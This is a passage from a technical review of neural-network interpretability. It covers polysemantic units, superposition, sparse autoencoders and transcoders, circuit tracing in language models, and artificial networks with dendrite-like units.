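For 100 features and 1,000 units, that is about five collisions. On average, the two weights have opposite signs in half of them. One feature then makes the unit's output positive and the other makes it negative, so a ReLU in the next layer can separate them, and the unit continues to represent both. If the signs match, the features interfere, and the unit stops representing at least one of them.

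A network with 100 features would need about 5,000 units to bring the expected number of collisions below one. Changing how training starts may require fewer units. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) gave units a negative initial bias, which made more of them monosemantic without making the network less accurate, even when there were fewer units than features.

The preliminary report's network received only one feature at a time, so sharing a unit never caused an error. One reader predicted that the effect would shrink or vanish if features often occurred together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely do, but acknowledged that training seldom includes this kind of penalty. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the units can have a similar effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a related hypothesis that dropout, which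 switches off random units during training, may lead a network to store features redundantly and so to mix them.

### Units that only look mixed

A unit can seem polysemantic because it computes an intermediate result. Suppose a network has to multiply x and y. One way is to use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

The product xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. The calculation needs the sum x + y as a single quantity. But a unit that computes this sum responds to a large x and to a large y, so a researcher who varied them one at a time would report two features.

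Other features need more than one dimension. Shi and colleagues describe work by Engels and colleagues on language models that represent days of the week as points on a circle. If a unit's output is the horizontal position on that circle, with Monday at 1, Tuesday and Sunday both produce 0.62. The unit seems to respond to three days, and it takes a second unit, for the vertical position, to tell Tuesday from Sunday. (Whether the circle is one feature or the result of squeezing several related features together is still disputed.)

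A unit in a language model can also appear to mix concepts because it responds to a word with several meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared unit activity for 407 ambiguous words such as "bank" in nine models of up to 70 billion parameters. The same word in two meanings produced more similar activity than two words with the same meaning. A unit that responds to both river banks and savings banks may therefore represent the word itself, in which case "the word bank" would be an accurate label. Shared spelling probably explains only a minority of cases. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard measure for this effect in GPT-2, about 10 percent of the units originally flagged as polysemantic were no longer flagged, though they consider this a lower bound.

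Sometimes an observer misses what a unit's triggers have in common. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* describes a ResNet-50 unit that responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Dreyer and colleagues describe the same unit's triggers as white spots, either on dark round objects or on birds' wings, which makes the triggers sound much more closely related. The common feature may also be one that nobody has a word for yet. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and might rely on a chemical structure that people don't initially understand.

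### Polysemanticity is not superposition

Polysemanticity means that a unit responds to several features, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. Shi and colleagues define superposition by two conditions: the features' directions overlap, and a single decoder can still recover every feature with acceptable accuracy. The triangle meets both conditions when features are rare, but the rotated pair of features fails the first because its directions are still at right angles. If a layer represents more features than it has units, some units must respond to several, but finding a polysemantic unit doesn't show that the layer represents this many features.

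These causes have different remedies. Rotating back to the original coordinates is enough for the two-feature example, and initializing training differently may prevent accidental sharing. Superposition requires a list of more directions than there are units, which dictionary features are meant to supply.

According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained network. Some of the evidence for superposition in language models comes from Gurnee and colleagues, whose work the survey also reviews. They found that the summed activations of three units distinguished one compound word almost perfectly from other combinations of its parts, although each unit also responded to unrelated phrases. Superposition would produce this pattern, but they did not try to show that the layer represented more features than it had units.

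### Splitting a unit by what drives it

The cell with inputs a, b, c and d fires in the same way for ab and cd, but an experimenter who could watch its branches would know which pair had caused a given spike. PURE, the method introduced by Dreyer and colleagues, is the nearest equivalent for an artificial unit. It assumes that each feature of a polysemantic unit has its own circuit, a set of units in earlier layers that drives the response. For every unit i in the layer below, it calculates

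R_i = A_i · ∂A_k/∂A_i

Here A_i is the lower unit's output, A_k is the output of the unit under study, and the derivative is the change in A_k per small change in A_i. For a standard unit with a positive sum, the derivative is the connecting weight, so R_i is the lower unit's contribution to that sum. The unit that adds an input for cats to an input for cars outputs 1 for either, but the contributions are (1, 0) for a cat and (0, 1) for a car.

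Dreyer and colleagues calculated these contributions for the 100 images that activated each unit most. They then sorted the images into groups with similar contributions, usually two, and treated each group as a "virtual" unit. They assigned each new image to the group whose average contributions were closest to its own.

They studied the layer before the output in three ResNet models. In ResNet-50, a few hundred of that layer's 2,048 units looked clearly polysemantic, and most of the others looked closer to monosemantic. PURE separated the lipsticks from the boars, and in another unit it separated badgers from the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. To score the groups, the researchers used CLIP, a model that represents similar images as nearby points. PURE's groups were better separated than those from an earlier approach based on the activity of the whole layer. That activity reflects everything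 in a photograph, including any aeroplanes or boats, even when the unit being studied responds to vegetation on the horizon.

CLIP's groupings don't always match what a unit responds to. One unit seems to respond to triangular shapes, whether in dogs' ears or toy windmills, but CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in separate groups. The researchers also have to choose the number of groups in advance, and two was too few for some units that had three kinds of trigger. Because PURE traces a unit's inputs back only one layer, it can't separate cats from cars if a unit in that layer has already merged them into one input. It can also miss a feature that doesn't appear in the 100 images that activate the unit most strongly.

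Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, propose a score for finding units that respond to several features. In ResNet-50, units in a later stage scored higher than those in an earlier one. Part of the score compares how strongly image patches group together with how strongly they do so in randomly rotated copies of the same data. This comparison is doubtful because rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the copies are grouped just as strongly. In a separate test that doesn't depend on the comparison, pasting in a patch that matched one of a unit's groups raised the unit's output more than pasting in unrelated patches.

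Unlike dendritic branches, PURE's groups exist only in the researcher's analysis. A branch combines its inputs before they reach the soma, but a standard artificial unit adds all its inputs in one sum. Later layers receive only the unit's single output, so they can distinguish lipstick from a boar only by using other units' outputs.

### What this means for the warning

The conclusion of the argument from likeness is often true, but not for the reason given. The two units in the triangle compute plain weighted sums, without even a threshold, yet each responds to several features. Labelling units one by one is therefore open to doubt regardless of how neurons work, which is the point of the argument from the choice of unit.

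How much to doubt that a unit represents a single feature depends on the network. Most units in the ResNet-50 layer that Dreyer and colleagues studied seemed to have one main feature. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that units corresponding to a clean feature seemed to be rare in large language models.

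## How well single units can be read in current models

According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, most researchers now believe that a language model's units are polysemantic, each standing for more than one feature, and are therefore a poor basis for analysing the model. People still label single units, however, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups found that units are more useful than this view suggests.

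The strength of the evidence that single units can be read depends on what "reading" means. It can mean that a unit is useful for tracing how a model produces an output, that the inputs that activate it most share a theme, or that it stands for exactly one feature, so that the unit's output means the same thing on any text and at any strength. A unit can meet either of the first two standards without meeting the third.

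### Labels for single units

Researchers first labelled units by inspecting them by hand. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2015 and 2016 researchers studying recurrent networks for text found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation and line length. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues automated the search in image networks with Network Dissection, which compares the parts of a picture where a unit is active with the parts people labelled as, for example, a lamp or a tree, and gives the unit the label that overlaps best.

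Ordinary text has no such labels, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations for the units of GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). GPT-4 read passages in which a unit was active, wrote a short explanation, and then used it to predict the unit's outputs (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024). The score was the correlation between the predicted and real outputs. The team published explanations for all 307,200 units, but only 5,203, under 2 percent, scored well. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, which has the same title as the paper, GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote, and larger models wrote better explanations than smaller ones. Some of the low scores may therefore be due to GPT-4's limits as an explainer rather than to the units.

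*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two harder tests to these explanations. The first checked whether a unit was active on all the texts that mention the proposed concept and no others. The second checked whether changing the unit's output changed how the model used the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

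### The interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues had already shown in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that a label can be convincing but wrong. They studied BERT, an early language model that can represent a sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and treated each number as a unit. The questions from the website Quora that activated unit 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most strongly began with dates and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels showed characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have found a plausible label.

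Two annotators read the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 randomly chosen units, and both found a pattern in 80 percent of cases, compared with only 14 percent for sets of ten random sentences. But across four collections of text, units averaged 2.5 different patterns each. Random directions, which mix all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions, also produced patterns in 82 percent of cases.

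Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its representation space. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The ten sentences farthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with something in common, whether or not the model uses that direction to represent anything.

The 768 numbers make up the vector that passes between BERT's blocks. This vector has no privileged coordinates, so it isn't surprising that single units did no better than random directions. Units inside a feedforward block may do better, but a label tested on only one kind of text is risky for them too.

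### Dictionary features

Many researchers responded to polysemantic units by looking for directions instead. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an auxiliary network that computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is a list of numbers from inside the model, such as the outputs of a layer's units. The list f contains the dictionary features and is usually much longer than x, and x̂ is an approximation of x computed from f. Training encourages x̂ to match x closely while keeping most entries of f at zero.

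In the earlier triangle example, a later layer could recover three features from two units as long as only one feature appeared at a time. An SAE does the same if the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec are the triangle's three directions and the biases are zero. It then replaces two units that each respond to several things with three dictionary features that each respond to one.

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* recounts that Trenton Bricken and colleagues used the method to split a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, and that Adly Templeton and colleagues later extracted about 34 million from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. A variant called a transcoder predicts a feedforward block's output from the block's input, so it can replace the block's whole computation.

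A dictionary's reconstruction x̂ never quite equals x, so some of the model's activity remains unexplained. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) cite work in which SAEs found meaningful-looking features even in a transformer with random weights. They also point out that few researchers had systematically compared dictionary features with the units they were supposed to improve on.

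### Tracing circuits through units

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits made of feedforward units in Llama 3.1 8B. One task was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They measured the model's preference for the right verb as

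m = (score of the right verb) − (score of the wrong verb)

and estimated each unit's contribution to it as

contribution ≈ Δv · ∂m/∂v

where Δv is the difference between the unit's outputs for the two sentences, and ∂m/∂v is the effect of a small change in its output on m. If a unit outputs 2.0 for "The parents" and 0.5 for "The parent", and each added unit of output raises m by 0.3, its contribution is 0.45. To calculate the derivatives, Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that agree with the original on the sentence being studied.

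They then kept the units with the largest contributions, held all the others at their average outputs, and ran the original model on new sentences. They scored the result by

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

where m_none is the preference that remains when every unit is held at its average. If the full model's preference is 5, the circuit's is 4.8 and m_none is 1, faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 95 percent. They also did the reverse, holding only the circuit at its averages to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

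About 200 of the model's 459,000 feedforward units gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because researchers compared them with the output of the whole feedforward block, after multiplication by w_down, which has no privileged coordinates. Using the units' own outputs instead made circuits about 100 times smaller, and RelP closed most of the remaining gap.

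Arora and colleagues also asked a chat-trained version of the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The method picked out 257 units, and the researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as units for Texas and units for saying a capital. Scaling a group's outputs up or down changed the model's first choice of word for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, scaling a single unit changed the answer from the capital to the state.

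This is good evidence that units are useful coordinates, but the labels were less exact. The Dallas group includes a unit whose description is mainly about Houston, and the group for saying "Austin" includes a unit for words that end in "un". Both units can help produce the right answer here, but they also respond to many other things in other contexts. The other 234 units had weaker descriptions or less obvious roles, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

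### Rebuilding a block and preserving behaviour

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested units on whole models instead of chosen tasks. In each feedforward block they kept only the strongest units at each position in the text, usually between 32 and 128, and discarded the rest. They measured the damage in two ways:

FVU = Σ |y − ŷ|² / Σ |y − ȳ|²

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained, where y is the block's real output, ŷ the simplified one and ȳ the average. KL divergence compares the original model's probabilities for the next word, p, with those of the simplified model, q. Lower values are better for both measures.

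Without further adjustment, units reconstructed the blocks' outputs poorly. In Gemma 3 4B, their fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. With a linear map trained to correct each block's output, units preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but transcoders still reconstructed the blocks' outputs more accurately.

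The two measures can disagree because later layers may ignore part of a block's output. Suppose the real output is (3, 4) and later layers use only the first number. Replacing the output with (3, 0) gives a squared error of 16 but does not change the model's behaviour, while replacing it with (2, 4) gives a squared error of only 1 but does change it. Some of what transcoders capture thus seems to matter little for the model's predictions.

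The comparison somewhat favours units because the linear map was trained partly to keep KL divergence low, while transcoders are trained mainly to reconstruct outputs. On another measure, how much of an answer a traced circuit accounts for, one family of transcoders did better than units at the circuit sizes researchers normally use.

### Dictionary features that copy units

Many transcoder features are copies of single units. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open-source transcoders and counted a match when a feature's input and output directions both had a cosine above 0.6 with those of the same unit. They counted a unit's positive and negative outputs separately. The table shows the results two-thirds of the way through four models of the same family.

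| Model | Units per layer | Share of the dictionary that matches a unit | Share of feature activations from matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Matching features are a minority of each dictionary, but they are active more than ten times as often as the others. They occur mostly in later layers. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations rises from almost nothing in the early layers to more than half around the middle layers.

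The share of dictionary features that match single units increases with model size. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this to the larger number of units, since each dictionary has about 262,000 features. That can't be the whole explanation, because the matching share rises sixfold from the smallest model to the largest while the number of units per layer only roughly triples. In the largest model, about 97,000 features match units, but a layer has only 43,008 units even when each sign counts separately, so many units must match several features.

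The copies are also the most reliable part of a dictionary. When the researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, in nearly every setting most of the features found by both were copies of units. Two dictionaries with about a million features each shared only 22,000, which is close to 20,480, the number of units in the layer with each sign counted separately.

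Another test compared the transcoder with the real block on how small changes in the input alter the output. Agreement was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. The copies alone also reached about 0.3, while the other features alone reached only about 0.05. Dictionaries are therefore weaker evidence against reading single units than they first appeared, because much of what they reliably find was already in the units.

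Ye and colleagues had found far fewer matches than Shabalin and Piotrowski. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, only 5.7 percent of units had a close counterpart in the transcoder (a cosine of at least 0.9), and 41 percent had nothing similar (no cosine as high as 0.3). More than half of the units fell in between. Their transcoder was also small, with 16,384 features. Shabalin and Piotrowski required a cosine of 0.7 and studied a later layer of Gemma 3 4B, where a transcoder with 32,000 features matched 78 percent of units and one with 256,000 matched 93 percent. The threshold, the layer and the size of the transcoder probably account for much of the difference between the studies.

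### Strong responses and weak ones

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether a unit's inputs share a theme with a sorting test, which measures how well a judge can distinguish the texts that activate one unit from those that activate another. Units in Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder features on texts from the top of each unit's range, but noticeably worse on texts from the whole range. The units' weaker responses fell into several coherent groups, much like the lipsticks and boars that PURE separated.

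A transcoder feature that copies a unit is typically active about a third as often as the unit. It seems to copy only one part of the unit's range, often the strong part. This would explain how a unit can look monosemantic when compared with its copy and still be polysemantic overall.

In one example, a prompt asks for a translation of the Russian word for "red". In one layer, Gemma 3 4B had no unit for red, but three polysemantic units were active together. Some transcoder features combined two to four units and responded specifically to red. For this concept, these features gave a better label than any single unit.

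Other tests found weaker themes, even among the strongest responses. In a study by Ye and colleagues, one author read the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 50 units, 50 SAE features and 50 transcoder features from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, without knowing which was which. This reader found no clear pattern for 36 of the units, 35 of the SAE features and 23 of the transcoder features. The exact numbers are uncertain, with one reader and 50 examples of each kind, but SAE features had no visible advantage over units.

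Automated scores can make units look more readable than this. In another of Ye and colleagues' tests, a language model summarized the texts that activated a unit and then predicted whether the unit would be active on new text. Units scored 0.71 and SAE features 0.78. Units scored 0.77 when only the ten strongest at each position counted as active. But the score was still 0.68 when random weights replaced the trained ones, so most of it did not depend on what the model had learned.

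A further test picks the single unit that best distinguishes texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. Across 113 such tasks, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that units did as well as transcoder features or better in all eight models they compared. The average AUC for units was between 0.81 and 0.86, and for detecting particular two-word phrases it reached 0.988. Yet the text that most strongly activated the chosen unit almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the top text contained the phrase in 75.6 percent of cases with one transcoder but in as few as 2.6 percent with another.

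A unit that adds an input for cats to an input for cars distinguishes photographs of cats from photographs of trees perfectly, with an AUC of 1, and would do so no matter how many other things it responded to. A high score on this kind of test therefore shows that a unit is informative about a property, but not that it stands for that property.

### Units that come closest to one feature

A unit that represents a single feature of the data may well have a counterpart in an independently trained model. A unit that represents a mixture is less likely to have one, because the other model will probably have mixed its features differently. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used this idea to study how units change as models grow. They ran the same text or images through two models, correlated every unit in one with every unit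 in the other, and kept the pairs in which each unit was the other's best match. They call these units "Rosetta Neurons".

In language models of up to 30 billion parameters and image models of up to 5 billion, the number of shared units followed

R = c · N^α

where N is the total number of units, c is a constant and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many units therefore has about three to five times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls to between a third and a half of what it was.

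The shared units also became more selective as models grew. In language models, Dravid and colleagues measured whether each unit promoted a few words much more than the rest by comparing its output weights with every word in the vocabulary. This selectivity rose with model size for shared units and stayed near zero for the others. In image models, GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 images that activated each unit most showed a single coherent feature. The proportion of units that passed rose with model size among shared units and fell among the rest.

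A simple model of limited capacity produces the same pattern. Rank the features by importance, and let the importance of feature r be r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Let s_r measure how cleanly some unit isolates feature r. The network then maximizes

Σ r^(−β) · log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a mixed feature cleaner helps more than polishing one that is already clean. At the optimum, a little more capacity must be worth the same for every feature that receives any, which gives

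1 + s_r = (r₀/r)^β

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and s_r = 0 for the rest. The cutoff grows in proportion to N^(1/β) in large networks. If β is 5/3 and the number of units grows tenfold, r₀ grows about fourfold and 1 + s_r grows about tenfold for each feature already above the cutoff. More features get a clean unit, and the clean ones become cleaner, while the units as a whole grow faster than the number of clean features.

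Dravid and colleagues used the output of one shared unit in Pythia 6.9B, an open language model, to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several programming languages. The unit scored 0.98 on a measure that combines the share of chosen functions that were JavaScript with the share of all the JavaScript functions that it found. Another unit that responded to JavaScript but had no counterpart in the second model scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random choice. The shared unit comes close to representing exactly one feature, and this test covered a whole collection instead of the ten strongest examples. However, the collection contained only code, so the test can't rule out that the unit also responds to something in ordinary prose.

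Readable weights don't guarantee a readable output either. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with one layer of units on artificial data in 25 clusters, each with its own rule for the right answer. With SwiGLU units, 58 percent of the active units had weights that matched one cluster, and 72 percent of those produced more than half of their squared output on that cluster. About 41 percent of active units therefore passed both tests, compared with about 10 percent when the units were ReLUs. This fits Arora and colleagues' suggestion that switching to gated units may have let language models represent more features while keeping their activity sparse.

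The evidence supports a one-to-one match between units and features for some units, especially shared ones in large models, but not as a general rule. It comes from open models much smaller than the strongest ones in use. Shabalin and Piotrowski's main results concern models that use all their units on every word, whereas most leading open models are mixtures of experts. Expert units may be more specific. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the text that most strongly activated a chosen unit contained the target phrase in 20.1 percent of cases, compared with almost none in models without experts.

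### Training a network to be readable

Researchers can also train a network so that its units are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. A network with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many units.

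On 20 simple tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit used two units in an early layer. One was positive for any opening quotation mark, and the other was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head used the first unit to find the opening mark and copied the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determined the closing mark.

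Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and among models with the same total number of weights, sparser ones are less capable. Gao and colleagues think it unlikely that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. They have begun linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that changing a readable part of the sparse model produces the corresponding change in the ordinary one.

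Even in these models, some units remained polysemantic. A few parts of the circuit for quotation marks had the same meaning across all the training text, but others did not, and circuits for harder tasks still spread concepts over several units that also had other functions. Sparsity also seems to make single weights easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

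### Doubts about features themselves

All this work assumes that a model's computation divides into features that someone could list, which some interpretability researchers doubt. For example, a program that repeats a step five times keeps a counter, and a person who saw only the program's inputs and outputs might never guess what the counter was for. If a language model has internal variables of this kind, the texts that activate them most may have nothing in common, because the meaning of such a variable depends on how the rest of the network uses it.

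A model may also follow a rule that no part of it represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. For example, a chess program could always move its knights legally through many small mechanisms working together, none of which represents the rule for knight moves. A search for the unit or dictionary feature that contains the rule would fail.

Longer lists of features don't necessarily help us understand a model better. Nine features are enough to describe animals of five species in four sizes. A large enough dictionary could instead learn a separate feature for each of the 20 combinations, and each would have a clear label, but the list would hide that the model represents species and size separately.

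Some findings about units fit these doubts. In one of Gao and colleagues' circuits, the size of a single number represents how deeply a list is nested, so the label "inside a list" would leave out the depth. The circuit averages over the preceding text, and the researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the brackets wrongly. They could not have predicted this from a label alone, because they needed to know how the circuit used the number.

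Addition in Llama 3.1 8B is a similar case. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe work that traced it to 28 units in one layer, whose responses rise and fall periodically as the numbers being added increase. When they removed the contributions of the transcoder features that copy these units, accuracy fell from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. The units are important, but it is hard to describe what each one does in a word or two. Researchers can measure a unit's contribution to an answer even when they can't name what it stands for.

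## Artificial networks whose units have dendrites

Premise L4 is that an element that performs a complicated computation has an output with several meanings. Engineers can test this by giving the units of an artificial network dendrites, training that network on the same data as a plain one, and comparing how well labels fit the units of each. Several groups have built networks with dendrites, mostly to improve accuracy or to learn many tasks at once, and a few also looked at how selective the units became.

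### Branches made of ordinary units

Chavlis and Poirazi (2024), in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, turned the two-layer model of a neuron into a trainable network for classifying images. Each branch is an ordinary unit that computes a weighted sum of 16 pixels and applies a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero. Each branch sends its output to one soma, which adds up the outputs of its branches and applies the same function. A fully connected layer then predicts the class.

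The researchers varied how the branches sampled the image. In one version, each branch received 16 pixels chosen at random. In two others, each branch received a 4 × 4 patch. The patches for one soma's branches could lie anywhere in the image in one of these versions, and were close together in the other. In a fourth version, every branch received the whole image. The plain network used for comparison had the same number of elements in each layer, with every possible connection between layers.

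On all five image datasets, the best dendritic network was more accurate than the best plain one, though sometimes only slightly. The largest gap was on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where networks with patches reached 57 percent accuracy and the plain network reached 49 percent. Dendritic networks with restricted sampling could also match the plain network's best accuracy with 10 to 1,000 times fewer adjustable parameters.

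To measure selectivity, Chavlis and Poirazi counted how many images of each class made an element's output positive, and calculated

H = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c − p₀ log₂ p₀

Here p_c is the fraction of all test images that belong to class c and activate the element, and p₀ is the fraction that leave it inactive. With ten equally common classes, H is 0.47 bits if the element is active for every image of one class and no others, and 2.16 bits if it is active for every image of five classes and no others. A second measure was the number of classes in which more than 400 of the 1,000 test images activated the element.

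Chavlis and Poirazi applied both measures to networks trained on Fashion MNIST, a set of pictures of ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags. Most elements in both layers of the dendritic networks responded to several classes, while most in the plain network responded to one. The results are shown as distributions without averages, so the difference is hard to quantify.

### Several classes, one feature

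This doesn't clearly support L4, because a class is not the same thing as a feature. Five of the ten classes (T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts) can have sleeves, so a unit that detected sleeves perfectly could score 2.16 bits even though it detected a single feature. Conversely, a unit that responded only to bags could be responding to two unrelated features of them.

Mixed responses are almost unavoidable in the branches. A branch that receives sixteen pixels has only 2 percent of a Fashion MNIST image, so whatever function it computes, it cannot separate a pullover from a coat if the two look alike in those pixels. "Bright at the left edge" might accurately describe what such a branch responds to, but it would apply to many kinds of clothing.

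The measures also treat weak and strong responses alike. A unit that outputs 5 for boots and 0.1 for every other class counts as responding to all ten. In language models, strong responses tend to be easier to label than weak ones, so a measure that leaves out strength may miss a unit's main feature.

Chavlis and Poirazi suggest that mixed responses are the likely reason for the dendritic networks' efficiency. Chavlis's later workshop abstract, *Dendrites as nature's blueprint for a more efficient AI*, makes the same claim without the word "likely". The experiments showed efficiency and mixed responses together, but didn't test whether changing one affected the other.

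### Nonlinearity, wiring or sampling

The difference in selectivity must come from how the two kinds of network are connected, through the sparse wiring between branches and somas and the restricted sampling of the image. The branches' nonlinearity can't explain it, because the plain network has as many elements in each layer and they apply the same function.

Chavlis and Poirazi separated the effects of restricted sampling and tree-structured wiring on efficiency. They gave plain networks restricted sampling, and they built sparse networks with random wiring in place of trees. Both features contributed. When a randomly wired network sampled the image in the same way as a dendritic one, the efficiency gap between them shrank but did not close. They did not repeat this comparison for selectivity, which they measured only in dendritic networks with restricted sampling and in the fully connected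 network.

Three of the dendritic networks had the same kind of wiring and 16 inputs per branch, and differed only in where those inputs came from. Responses were more mixed when the pixels came from patches than when they were scattered. This suggests that sampling affects selectivity independently of wiring, though wiring may affect it too.

Sparse wiring doesn't have to make a network harder to read. Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers that had unusually compact circuits, and removing only the units in a circuit severely impaired the model on the corresponding task. Training determined which connections survived in those models, whereas Chavlis and Poirazi fixed the connections in advance, so a branch that was assigned an unhelpful input patch kept that patch throughout training.

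Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, varied more of the design separately, including the rule by which a branch combines its inputs. They compared

u_add = E − I + C

u_shunt = (E + C) / (1 + E + I + G)

where E and I are the excitatory and inhibitory input to a branch, C is the weighted output of the branches farther out, and G is the sum of the weights on those branches. Inhibition subtracts in the first rule and divides in the second, as in the formula for the fly's T4 cells. For an outermost branch with an E of 2, raising I from 0 to 3 takes the result from 2 to −1 under addition, and from 0.67 to 0.33 under shunting. A smooth, bounded function then converts the result into the branch's output.

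In one experiment on CIFAR-10, each neuron had 120 branches in four levels, and the shunting and additive rules gave similar accuracy. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all the outermost branches with their averages, accuracy fell by 26.1 percentage points under shunting but by only 1.2 under addition. Someone labelling the outermost branches of the additive network might find a clear theme in each, even though the network hardly used their signals.

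Safaai and colleagues also trained ten neurons with six branches each to recognize handwritten digits, one neuron per digit. In the shunting network they examined, each soma responded most strongly on average to its own digit, though the responses to different digits overlapped. Excitatory synapses tended to sit on pixels that are bright in the neuron's digit, and inhibitory synapses on pixels that are dark in it but bright in others. Branches evidently don't prevent a readable output, but the researchers had assigned each neuron its digit, so the experiment can't show whether such outputs arise without that assignment.

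More computation can even make a network easier to interpret in one sense. Hu and colleagues compare dendrites to Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which every connection applies its own learned curve and the units only add. They report that these networks have been more accurate and more interpretable than standard networks with more parameters. Each curve has one input and can be plotted, which mainly helps show how the network computes rather than what its units represent.

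### Units gated by context

Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, gave dendrites a different job, which was to tell a unit when to take part. Their unit computes

y = (w · x + b) · σ(d)

where x is the ordinary input and σ is a sigmoid that ranges from 0 to 1. The value d comes from a set of dendritic segments. Each segment j computes u_j · c, where c is a list of numbers that describes the context and u_j is the segment's own list of weights, and d is whichever of these results is largest in absolute size. If the ordinary sum is 2, the output is 1.9 when d is 3 and about 0.1 when d is −3. The layer then keeps only its strongest outputs and sets the rest to zero.

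One test used a simulated robot arm that had to learn ten tasks at once, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. The context was the identity of the current task. The dendritic network succeeded in 87.5 percent of attempts on average, compared with 76.6 percent for a plain network that received the same information as ordinary input. On the hardest task, picking up an object and placing it somewhere, the figures were 47.7 and 17.3 percent. A larger plain network, with 1.7 million more parameters than the dendritic one, reached 73.1 percent overall.

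The dendritic network also had sparse weights and kept only a quarter of its units active, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dendrites. Iyer and colleagues tested dendrites and sparse activity separately on another problem, in which a network learns a sequence of tasks, each to read handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a different way. Each helped without the other, but the combination was significantly better than either. Letting more units be active at once reduced accuracy sharply, while adding dendritic segments raised it only a little.

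Iyer and colleagues charted how often each of 64 units in the trained network was active in each of ten tasks. Most were frequently active in only a few. These units with dendrites look specialized, the reverse of what Chavlis and Poirazi found, but Iyer and colleagues didn't chart a plain network for comparison. The two results don't conflict, because Chavlis and Poirazi looked at how many classes of image activate a unit rather than how many tasks it takes part in, and the dendrites in the two designs do different things.

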